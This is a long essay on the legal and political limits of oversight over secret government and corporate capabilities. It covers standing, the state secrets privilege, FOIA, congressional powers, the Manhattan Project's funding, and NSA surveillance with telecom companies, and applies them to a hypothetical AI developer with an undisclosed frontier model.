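In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to people whom the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel to meetings rather than use the phone. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing to sue. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on several guesses, including that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it and pick up their conversations. Their travel costs did not count, because plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money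 to avoid a harm that may never come. The majority also rejected the argument that they should be allowed to sue because nobody else might be able to.

The plaintiffs needed evidence that only the government had, and a person harmed by Company A's model would face the same problem. Suppose a rival company lays off a researcher because it can't keep up with Company A. Even if she finds out about the model, she must identify something unlawful that caused the layoff. A software firm that lost an NSA contract to Company A would have a better case, if it knew the contract existed. Legislators rarely do better as plaintiffs. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not sue just because a new law had reduced their power as legislators.

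If a case does begin, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) began with the crash of a bomber testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) describes the two-step test the Supreme Court adopted. First, the head of the department controlling the information must consider the matter personally and claim the privilege in writing. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose secrets that national security requires the government to keep. She may decide this without seeing the evidence.

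The declassified accident report, which relatives found in 2000, showed the weakness of that arrangement. It described poor maintenance and gave little detail about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still rejected the families' claim that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court.

In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the state secrets privilege to the location of a secret prison, which journalists and others had long reported was in Poland. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at the secret prison. The Court ruled that official confirmation could still do harm, and that statements by former contractors could amount to confirmation. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that judges should not pretend that well-known facts were secret.

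For Company A, the ruling matters most after it becomes a contractor. If a newspaper reported that the NSA used the model and the losing bidder sued, the government could object to testimony from Company A's engineers because their answers would confirm the report. The government could step in even if the bidder had sued only the company. Only the government can claim the privilege, so in a purely commercial lawsuit Company A would have to ask the judge for an order protecting its trade secrets. Such an order limits who may see the evidence but normally leaves it in the case, so the judge and the other side's lawyers would learn about the model.

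FOIA avoids the problem of standing. Anyone may request an executive agency's records, for any reason, and can sue if the agency refuses. People have already sued under FOIA over the government's 2026 framework for reviewing AI models. But FOIA does not apply to companies, even when they work for the government, or to the president's closest advisers. The public could not get the chief of staff's notes of the January meeting until at least five years after the president left office. Of the two officials Company A told, only the NSA director runs an agency that has to answer FOIA requests.

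The NSA would have several grounds for refusing a Freedom of Information Act request. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, such as the agency's assessment of how useful the model would be to a foreign power. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and a 1959 law protects almost anything about the NSA's activities, whether or not it is classified. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, such as a memo recommending how to respond to Company A. The company's own slides would not normally qualify as internal advice, but exemption 4 could cover them if they contain confidential business information.

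An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records when admitting their existence would reveal a secret. A requester who receives that answer from the NSA cannot tell whether the agency has many records on Company A or has never heard of its model.

### How Congress can find out

Congress has stronger tools than a member of the public. It can refuse to pay for an agency's work until the agency answers its questions, and committees can subpoena both companies and officials. Company A would probably be the better target, because it has its own records of what the model does and whom the company told, and it cannot claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications with advisers confidential.

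Officials are harder to compel because, although a chamber can vote to hold a witness in contempt, the Justice Department, which is part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute. In December 2021 the House voted to hold Mark Meadows, a former White House chief of staff, in contempt for defying a subpoena, but the department declined to prosecute him. Getting testimony through a lawsuit can take two years, which is a long time to wait for information about an AI model. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

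Congress can also use its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which must investigate a program if a committee with jurisdiction asks it to and can demand agency records. In 2002 the GAO sued for records showing which companies and lobbyists had met with Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the head of the GAO lacked standing, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 affirming the GAO's right to sue for agency records, but the GAO still cannot sue over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

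Most of these powers belong to the majority party. Its members chair the committees, schedule the hearings and choose which committee staff receive clearances, and many House chairs can issue a subpoena without the minority's agreement. If the president's party controls both chambers, the people who can investigate Company A's meeting may have the least political interest in doing so. The minority can write letters, which officials often ignore. But an old law requires agencies to answer any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart. It is unsettled whether those members can enforce the law in court. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on the question but ended it in 2023 without deciding.

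Committees also need some idea of what they are looking for, though asking a broad question could partly solve this. A committee could ask every frontier developer, twice a year, whether it has an internal model much stronger than anything on sale and which officials know about it. Company A would then have to answer truthfully, refuse and draw attention, or lie and risk prosecution.

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that two black boxes make it hard to oversee how agencies use AI. The first is national security secrecy, which hides what agencies do. The second is AI itself, whose users and makers often cannot explain how it reached a result. According to *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book published by the Miller Center, congressional committees have long struggled to understand complex technology even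 when they gain access to a secret program, and Congress as a whole knew far too little about AI before mid-2023.

Officials may not understand the technology much better than the legislators and judges they brief. Deeks cites a case that didn't involve AI, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and then misdescribed them to the court that supervises such surveillance. She expects such mistakes to become common as agencies adopt systems that are harder to explain. If the NSA director misunderstood Company A's slides, an honest briefing could mislead Congress.

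Deeks writes mainly about AI that the government itself uses, so her argument applies most directly to Company A once an agency adopts its model. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Faiza Patel (2025) points out that notification laws such as the one for covert action assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI system may run all day in the background and contribute to thousands of decisions. The NSA could use Company A's model a little more each week without anyone ever having to decide whether its use had become "significant".

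Because Congress depends on the executive for information and courts have to wait for cases, Deeks also looks for other checks. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which she named technology companies among the outsiders who can sometimes see what is kept secret and have some influence over the executive. Faiza Patel doubts that they will use that influence, since AI companies have pushed hard for the government to adopt their products. A company that could tell Congress everything about its model might hold back because it hopes for an NSA contract.

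## How Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it

None of the notification laws existed during the Second World War, when the US government built the atomic bomb and hid it from nearly all of Congress. The Army's Manhattan Project had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Congress had 531 members in 1944, and officials told seven of them what the money was for, mainly because the project had grown too expensive to pay for without asking.

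### Spending without asking, 1941 to 1943

The first sums were small enough to hide inside an ordinary agency. The Bureau of Standards, the government's small physics laboratory, supported the scientists who first studied whether a bomb was possible, according to Pry's *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (2010). On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, discussed with President Roosevelt how much a bomb project would cost and how long it would take. Roosevelt said he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

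In March 1942 Roosevelt sent Bush a short note that authorised building weapons and required "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat those words as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project, which in Pozen's terms would make it a deep secret. The history *The Manhattan Project* records that Roosevelt approved full-scale plants that December, after a report in which Bush had itemised half a billion dollars of spending.

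Congress did not vote on that half billion. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, later recalled that the War Department gave him money it already had, whenever he needed it. Most of it came from two accounts. "Engineer Service, Army" paid for the work of the Army Corps of Engineers, and "Expediting Production" was a broad heading for speeding up the manufacture of war supplies. Congress had approved both accounts, so in a narrow sense it had agreed to the spending, but a member who read the budget could not have learned from it that any of the money was for a bomb.

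The secrecy was partly aimed at Congress itself. By Wellerstein's account, project leaders thought Germany probably couldn't stop the bomb by learning about it, but Congress could, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. So they were protecting the project from a decision Congress was entitled to make, as well as from German spies. Groves applied his rule that people should know only what their own job required to legislators too, so holding office, even elected office, did not entitle anyone to information.

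### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project was outgrowing the accounts that paid for it. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, reports that project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945. They also had to start planning who would run the program after the war. Roosevelt told Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to brief the leaders of both parties.

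On February 18, 1944, the three men met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall described how atomic bombs might help win the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators. Two were the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White. The others, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, were the chairman and senior minority member of the subcommittee that handled military spending.

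Both groups promised their support at once, with little to go on except who was asking. Catie Edmondson reconstructed the funding for a January 2024 New York Times article and discussed it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. According to Edmondson, Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission before the meeting. She found that another senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and warned not to tell even his staff where he was going, so he had no chance to ask anyone what questions to raise. Bush's explanation, published in 1949, was that members of Congress trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson.

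Groves described the arrangement that followed in the House. Rayburn would learn in advance where the Army had put the money in the spending bill, and would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had gone over these items with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question the items. Everyone else would hear only the most general reasons. After officials had briefed the three leaders as representatives of Congress, the leaders' main task was to keep other members from asking about the money.

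The effort to hide the bomb's funding from Congress succeeded. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers on the 1944 military spending bill and found that nobody asked what "expediting production" meant. In 1947, Senator Millard Tydings told a story in which Marshall requested a billion dollars from the Appropriations Committee and told it not to ask why, and the committee asked only whether a billion would be enough.

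Accounts of the 1944 briefings differ on the amount of money and the number of legislators. Statecraft reports that Congress authorised $800 million that year, about $12 billion in today's dollars. The National Counterintelligence Center gives $600 million, but that was the minimum project leaders estimated before the briefings, so both figures may be right. Statecraft says that eight legislators knew, and Edmondson says "seven or eight". The official account and Pry both name three in the House and four in the Senate, and none of these sources names an eighth. The count also depends on what counts as knowing, since some members of the Appropriations Committee knew only that there was an item they should leave alone.

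*How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who wrote that most of the findings in Edmondson's article had long been known and that she had made a number of errors. The basic sequence of events doesn't depend on her work, because Groves and the official account both give it.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the evidence comes from the executive branch. Edmondson found that the legislators involved had worked hard to keep the secret out of documents written at the time. According to an archive's summary, Thomas's *Legislative Activity in the Development of the Atomic Bomb* was a later attempt to collect statements from the senators who had taken part. Groves had started much earlier. In late 1944, before the bomb was finished, he commissioned what became the Department of Energy's 36-volume *Manhattan District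 History*, and his staff prepared only a handful of copies.

### What the subcommittees heard

The closest record of what officials told the spending committees is *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 25, 1945), by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson. He wrote it for Stimson, his superior, the day after the meeting it describes, so he had less reason to tidy the story than people who wrote memoirs.

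Patterson said that getting money from Congress while keeping the secret was a constant problem. The project now employed 120,000 people, whom the Army had struggled to recruit. Legislators were hearing about it from their constituents, including stories of waste and expensive housing, and were growing impatient that they could officially learn nothing about such a large and costly project.

He wrote that officials had occasionally mentioned the project "in a general way" in secret sessions with the House subcommittee on military appropriations, and that both he and Marshall had testified off the record. This seems to conflict with Groves, who recalled the House leaders saying that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with Tydings's story, in which Marshall explained nothing.

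Patterson's description of one session resolves much of the conflict. Two weeks earlier, he and the War Department's budget officer had gone to the House Deficiencies Subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money during the year, to ask permission to move other War Department funds into "expediting production". In closed session, they told members that the money was for the Manhattan District project, and that the project was extremely secret, the president had directed it and it was vital to winning the war. When members asked how much the project had spent so far, the two men said $1.2 billion. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

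The members therefore knew the project's name, price and importance, but not what it made. Officials could truthfully say they had told members about the project, even though nobody had mentioned a bomb. The secret had become shallow for the people in that room, who could have refused the money until someone explained the project but chose not to. Apart from the rumours, it was still a nearly deep secret for most of their colleagues.

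### Representative Engel's threat

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, refused to accept this. Edmondson describes him as a budget hawk who paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste. He had insisted on visiting the project about a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. On February 23, 1945, Engel wrote to Stimson, threatening to oppose the project's budget and make public what he had heard unless officials told him the secret.

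The letter, which Wellerstein has published, reports that James Conant of Harvard and other scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product could destroy Berlin. Engel thought these claims far-fetched. They were close to the truth, but he had heard them through gossip and could not check them, so he was less able to judge the project than a member of Congress who had heard a dull but accurate briefing.

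The next day Patterson took Groves to Representative John Taber's office to meet Taber, Engel and Representative Wigglesworth, all members of the Appropriations Committee. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself. If that was true, the official asking for the money could not have explained what it was buying. He vouched for the project by pointing to Bush, the companies doing the work and Groves. He also scolded Engel for having dictated such a letter to a stenographer. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what public money was for, and that he would demand an investigation unless he found out more.

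The timing helped him because the full House was due to debate the Deficiencies Subcommittee's report that Wednesday, three days after Patterson wrote his memorandum. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found most friendly, urged him to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson. The figures would answer the complaint about waste without revealing what the plants produced.

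Patterson also suggested that the leaders who already knew, together with the chairmen of the two appropriations committees, consider choosing two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main sites. In the National Counterintelligence Center's slightly different account, Engel called on Patterson, and Stimson and Taber persuaded Engel to drop his objections in return for a visit to some outlying installations. Patterson is the better witness to his own meeting, though Stimson may well have made the deal afterwards.

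In May 1945 five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, spent two days at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Army enriched uranium. They went home satisfied with the spending and ready to support the next budget. Groves wrote that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's stories, and could find no record of what Engel thought. No senators visited until after the Japanese surrender. By May the government had built the plants and spent well over a billion dollars, so the visitors could look for waste, but it was largely too late for them to decide whether to build a bomb.

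### Truman, and the rest of the government

Senator Harry Truman had encountered the project earlier, as chairman of a committee that investigated waste in the war effort. The committee decided to visit the Hanford plutonium site near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist announced that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in the state. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely, and Stimson persuaded Truman to put off the investigation until after the war.

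Truman became vice president in January 1945 and, according to Pry, did not know about the project until Roosevelt died on April 12 and Stimson briefed him as president. *The Manhattan Project* notes that the previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had received a briefing on uranium research in July 1941. Both men held the same office, so what they knew depended on whom Roosevelt and his advisers chose to tell. The United States attacked Hiroshima less than four months after Truman learned about the bomb.

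Others close to the president also learned of the project late. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written that September, records that Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's military chief of staff, had only recently received full information. For several months, the Speaker of the House may well have known more than Leahy did. The memo also mentions that Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter visited Roosevelt because he was worried about how the government would handle the project after the war. Roosevelt apparently pretended not to know what he meant.

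State governments knew no more than most of Congress. The federal government took thousands of acres at Oak Ridge and gave more than 1,000 residents three weeks to leave, without telling them or Tennessee's governor what the land was for.

The disclosure table for the bomb needs a column for each stage, because the answers changed.

| Recipient | 1941–1943 | 1944 | 1945, before Hiroshima | What it could do about it |
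|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president | Wallace hears of the research in July 1941 | Wallace still in office | Truman learns of it only after becoming president | Advise the president or succeed him |
| Party leaders and two senior Senate appropriators | Nothing | The bomb's purpose, cost and likely power | The same | Help the money through or block it |
| House appropriations subcommittees | Little or nothing | A secret project, in general terms | The $1.2 billion spent, then a tour for five committee members | Refuse money, ask questions |
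| Truman's committee | A refusal when it asks to visit Hanford | Nothing | Nothing | Hold hearings, publish findings |
| Other members of Congress | Nothing | Rumours | Rumours | Vote on the whole military budget |
| Courts | Disputes over land at Hanford | One justice has heard of the project | Nothing more | Rule on the land cases |
| State governments | No explanation for the land taken in Tennessee | Nothing | Nothing | Protest, question federal officials |
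| The public | Local news of construction, without its purpose | The same | The same | Vote, complain to Congress |

### How the secret survived so many people

With 120,000 people at work, information leaked constantly. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014) cites the Manhattan District's count of more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who should not have had it. Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

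Most of the count dates from September 1943 onward. If it covers the two years to the end of the war, it comes to about 0.6% of the workforce a year, close to the 0.5% in the earlier leak example. At that rate, a leak among 120,000 people is practically certain. There were leaks, but few revealed the bomb. Groves had divided the work so that most employees did not know what their plant made. Some workers at one plant were given a plausible false explanation to help them do their jobs.

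The press also helped keep the secret. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium and plutonium. It allowed some local news about the sites because complete silence would have drawn more attention. Compliance was voluntary, but reporters had wartime reasons to go along. According to Edmondson, Rayburn told a historian that he once caught one of the briefed legislators with a reporter who had evidently just heard the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

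Secrecy did not keep the project from the Soviet Union, whose agents had sources in its laboratories at Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on much of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Soviet intelligence knew far more about the project than Engel, who was voting on its funding.

### How far the case applies to an AI company

Company A resembles the Manhattan Project in some ways. A few executive officials know about an important capability and can cite a foreign rival as a reason for secrecy, and both they and the people building it may fear what Congress would do. However, Roosevelt ordered the bomb and government money paid for it, so the executive controlled the information from the start, whereas Company A owns its model. The chief of staff cannot order the company's engineers to keep their knowledge from a senator the way Groves could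 order an Army officer, at least until they sign a secrecy agreement for government work. But Congress had a claim on the Manhattan Project's records because the government had produced them with money from Congress, and it has no automatic claim on a company's records.

The war also made people more willing to stay silent. Pry argues that Americans after Pearl Harbor put national survival above party, and that today's partisanship might make such trust impossible even under an equally grave threat. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson much the same, adding that a legislator today would want the publicity. Edmondson was less sure, because members who reach the senior national security posts tend to keep things to themselves. Her point applies more to a briefing for the Gang of Eight than to one for all of Congress, and Rayburn's story suggests that telling even a group of seven in wartime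 carried some risk of a leak.

The most important difference between these cases is money. Officials told the congressional leaders about the bomb when existing accounts could no longer pay for it. They gave the Deficiencies Subcommittee a spending total when they wanted to transfer funds in February 1945, and they took Engel to Oak Ridge before the next year's budget. Truman's committee had asked just as seriously and could hold hearings, but it did not control appropriations, and officials did not take it to Oak Ridge. The comparison is imperfect because Truman agreed to drop his inquiry and Engel refused to drop his. Still, each time Congress learned more, the executive needed money or expected to need it soon.

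A company with enough revenue and investment never has to ask Congress for money. The entire Manhattan Project cost about $33 billion in today's money, by Statecraft's conversion. If Company A can raise that much from customers and investors, no legislator has to vote on it, and someone like Engel can't use a funding debate as a threat. The investors may ask what they are paying for, but they can keep the answer to themselves and may have a financial reason to. A government contract too large for existing budgets would still give somebody in Congress the kind of leverage Engel had.

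Legislators would also get fewer clues from their constituents. Hanford and Oak Ridge displaced families, crowded local housing and drew workers from all over the country, and nobody could say what the sites were for. An AI company's data centre may cause some of the same complaints, but its purpose seems obvious because everyone knows the company sells AI services. Company A could replace the model running there with a much stronger one without putting up a new building. The secret is most likely to leak through Company A's staff, because an engineer who uses the model for research every day knows roughly what it can do, whereas a machine operator at Oak Ridge knew too little to reveal much.

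Officials could also foresee an end to the bomb's secrecy from Congress, because using the weapon would reveal it. In October 1944 Bush and Conant were already urging Stimson to prepare for postwar legislation. On August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the project. Congress quickly took up the subject, and in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it required that a congressional committee be kept informed. It has not always used its powers since. Representative John Garamendi (2026), in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, describes Congress as taking an active part in nuclear oversight "at times". But after Hiroshima every legislator knew there was something to oversee, whereas Company A could use its model for years without any event that would alert them to it.

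## Telecommunications companies that cooperated with the executive in secret

Telegraph and telephone companies are closer to Company A than the Manhattan Project is, because they were private businesses that dealt secretly with one branch of government, while the Manhattan Project belonged to the government from the start. From 1945 to 1975, and again from 2001 to 2007, officials asked these companies for copies of messages. Both times, some companies feared that helping was illegal and asked officials for assurances.

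### SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies for copies, according to the Church Committee's 1976 Senate report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. An ITT official refused outright. Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. The presidents of ITT and RCA both said they would cooperate if the Attorney General approved.

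The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but the executives were willing to ignore that advice if the Attorney General promised protection. The executives also feared that a union, which had often reported minor breaches of communications rules, might expose this one. All three companies were taking part by early October, although the committee found no proof that the Attorney General had promised anything.

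In 1947 the companies also wanted an assurance from the president. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next secretary renewed the assurance in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked again. The assurance covered them only until Truman's administration ended in January 1953, but ITT and RCA kept handing over telegrams for another 22 years.

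Forrestal's office tried to make the arrangement legal. In June 1948 it told the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees about the companies and asked for a change to the law against disclosing messages. The Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, but some members disagreed, so it let the chairman decide whether to send the bill to the full Senate. The Defense Department told him that it did not want the matter discussed there, and the bill apparently went no further. As with the atomic bomb, officials informed a few legislators when they needed something from Congress, but this time they dropped the request when it risked exposing the secret.

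Over time, even people responsible for SHAMROCK came to know little about it. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known about it. The few mid-level managers at the companies who knew about it assumed that someone had once approved it. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union's international business found an NSA microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The NSA's courier could not tell the company the basis for the arrangement.

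The NSA originally wanted the coded messages of certain foreign targets. But after RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, the NSA could search the telegrams electronically for names on its watch lists, which came to include American antiwar and civil rights activists. Analysts were eventually reading about 150,000 messages a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was reading Americans' telegrams, and the companies never asked. A developer that gives an agency a copy of its model could similarly end up not knowing how the agency uses it.

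The Secretary of Defense ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, as the Senate committee began investigating it. The NSA at first offered to brief only two senators, but gave the committee details in September, after newspapers published parts of the story. Senator Frank Church publicly read out the findings that November. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

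### What the companies supplied after 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to carry out some of this surveillance without going to the court. He renewed the order about every 45 days, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies. The administration later acknowledged part of the program, the interception of international communications when there was reason to believe that one party was linked to al-Qaeda.

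The *NSA IG Report* describes the companies' role in more detail. It is a classified working draft by the NSA's Inspector General, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, and it identifies companies only by letters. Two companies contacted the NSA soon after the September 11 attacks to ask how they could help. One offered its domestic calling records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested the FBI instead.

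After Bush signed the order, NSA staff visited three companies and told them that participation was voluntary. Each agreed within days. All three gave the NSA the content of phone calls and emails. Two also sent it records of every call on their long-distance and international networks, hourly or daily. These records showed which numbers had been in contact, so analysts could trace the numbers linked to a suspect's phone and then the numbers linked to those.

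The telegraph companies could find no record of what officials had promised them, but the companies in the new program had letters. The NSA sent 147 of them to five companies between October 2001 and December 2006. In the first ones, the agency stated that the president had authorised the request and that the Attorney General agreed it was legal. No law required the Attorney General's approval, but Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told the Offices of Inspectors General that it was important for the companies to know he had given it.

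Some companies wanted more than a letter from the NSA. In 2003 one of the original three asked for the Attorney General's written opinion and received a letter that called the request lawful and directed the company to comply. An internet provider did not take part because of possible liability, even though its chief executive had reportedly agreed to help. When another company's general counsel wanted advice from an outside law firm, the NSA dropped the company because it decided that the company's help was not worth the risk of telling more people.

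### Four legislators and one judge

On October 25, 2001, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on the program: Nancy Pelosi, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. The Offices of Inspectors General counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff by January 2007, but only 17 took place before the press exposed the program in December 2005. Hayden recalled that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping it.

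On July 17, 2003, after a briefing, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, expressed his doubts in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. Media Matters (2006) published the letter, in which Rockefeller said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He kept a copy and released it in December 2005. The journalist James Risen, quoted by EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

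Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefing. When the letter came out, he told The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Cheney later said in an interview that everyone in the room had supported the program (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*). Rockefeller's letter is better evidence of his own view because he wrote it the same day as the briefing, but he did not ask anyone to stop anything. Roberts was right that senators have tools, but Rockefeller's party was in the minority, and to use them he would have needed votes from colleagues who did not know about the program.

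After the disclosure, legislators could object more effectively. In June 2006 Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Cheney to protest the program and said he was doing so "to establish a public record".

At first, only the presiding judge of the surveillance court knew about the program. Hayden briefed Judge Royce Lamberth on January 31, 2002, because the Justice Department worried that information from the program would turn up in applications to the court. Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, heard about it that May. Officials let her read a short legal memorandum but not keep it, and in August they let her see the president's order at her request. The other judges learned of the program from the newspapers and were not briefed until January 2006.

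Until 2004, the officials who briefed the presiding judge, Kollar-Kotelly, did not ask her for a decision. No case about the program was before the court, so it expressed no view on whether the program was legal. These details come from the NSA's draft. In a statement quoted in emptywheel's *What Happened to That Third Branch Oversight?* (2013), a national security blog post, Kollar-Kotelly said the draft had "major omissions, and some inaccuracies" about her actions.

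### The dispute of March 2004

The strongest resistance came from within the executive. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who advised on the program, and even his superior did not know about it. His successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious faults in his work. Yoo had argued that FISA did not apply to wartime operations, without mentioning that FISA allows surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declares war. His memoranda also did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing.

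Attorney General John Ashcroft fell seriously ill on March 4, 2004, leaving his deputy, James Comey, in charge. Comey refused to approve the program without changes, and the existing order was due to expire on March 11. On March 10, Cheney and other officials called in the Gang of Eight, but invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales's notes record a consensus that the program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Senator Tom Daschle later denied that there had been one. The Justice Department's inspector general did not interview the legislators, and so did not resolve the disagreement.

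That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Comey testified that Ashcroft described his legal concerns and then pointed to Comey as the acting Attorney General. Bush renewed the order the next day with only Gonzales's certification. Hayden decided that the NSA would carry on, partly because the legislators at the March 10 meeting had been supportive. Gonzales said Bush had called that meeting to tell the legislators about the impasse with the Justice Department, but nobody from the department was there to explain its objections.

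Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted letters of resignation. After talking to Comey and Mueller, Bush decided on March 17 to change the program. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk on March 26. In July the surveillance court gave the NSA essentially the same power again, but specified which data links the agency could use and limited how many people could see the results.

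In Pozen's imagined assassination plot, a secret becomes less secure when a few Justice Department lawyers learn of it, and much the same happened here. The lawyers changed the program because the White House wanted their approval and feared their resignations. The court could add limits because the NSA now needed a court order. Rockefeller had no similar leverage, because the president could renew the program without his consent.

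The companies had a clue that something was wrong. On March 12, 2004, the NSA wrote to them that the president's counsel had approved the latest order, whereas its earlier letters had cited the Attorney General. The three main companies kept providing phone calls to the NSA until the program ended in January 2007.

| Recipient | SHAMROCK, 1945–1975 | Surveillance program, October 2001 to December 2005 | What it could do about it |
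|---|---|---|---|
| President | Truman approves it, but later presidents apparently do not know | Bush authorises it and renews it about every 45 days | Change or end it |
| Justice Department | The Attorney General approves by 1947, but it is unclear which later ones know | Ashcroft and very few lawyers at first, then more from 2003 | Refuse approval, threaten to resign |
| Congressional leaders | No known briefing | Intelligence committee leaders from October 2001, the Gang of Eight together in March 2004 | Object in private, seek votes on money or disclosure |
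| Other legislators | Two Judiciary chairmen in 1948, and senators who discuss a bill in closed session | Little or nothing | Hold hearings, change the law |
| Courts | Nothing | The surveillance court's presiding judge from January 2002 | Rule on an application or a lawsuit |
| State governments | Nothing | Nothing | Investigate the companies, sue |
| The public | Nothing until 1975 | Nothing until December 2005 | Sue, change telephone company, vote |

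### Lawsuits and immunity

The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, and the next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers. Dozens of similar suits followed against AT&T and other companies. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, but in July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the AT&T case.

Under one federal law, a customer whose records a telephone company unlawfully gives to the government can claim at least $1,000, so a company that handed over the records of 15 million customers could in principle owe $15 billion. Customers could still sue despite the NSA's letters and the Attorney General's January 2006 certification to the three main companies that the law required no warrant.

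The companies therefore needed help from Congress, most of whose members had known nothing about the program. In October 2007, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill to protect the companies, with a report submitted by its new chairman, Rockefeller. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate voted to grant immunity for assistance given between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, while the House wanted a court to consider the matter. The Senate largely prevailed, and the president signed the FISA Amendments Act on July 10, 2008.

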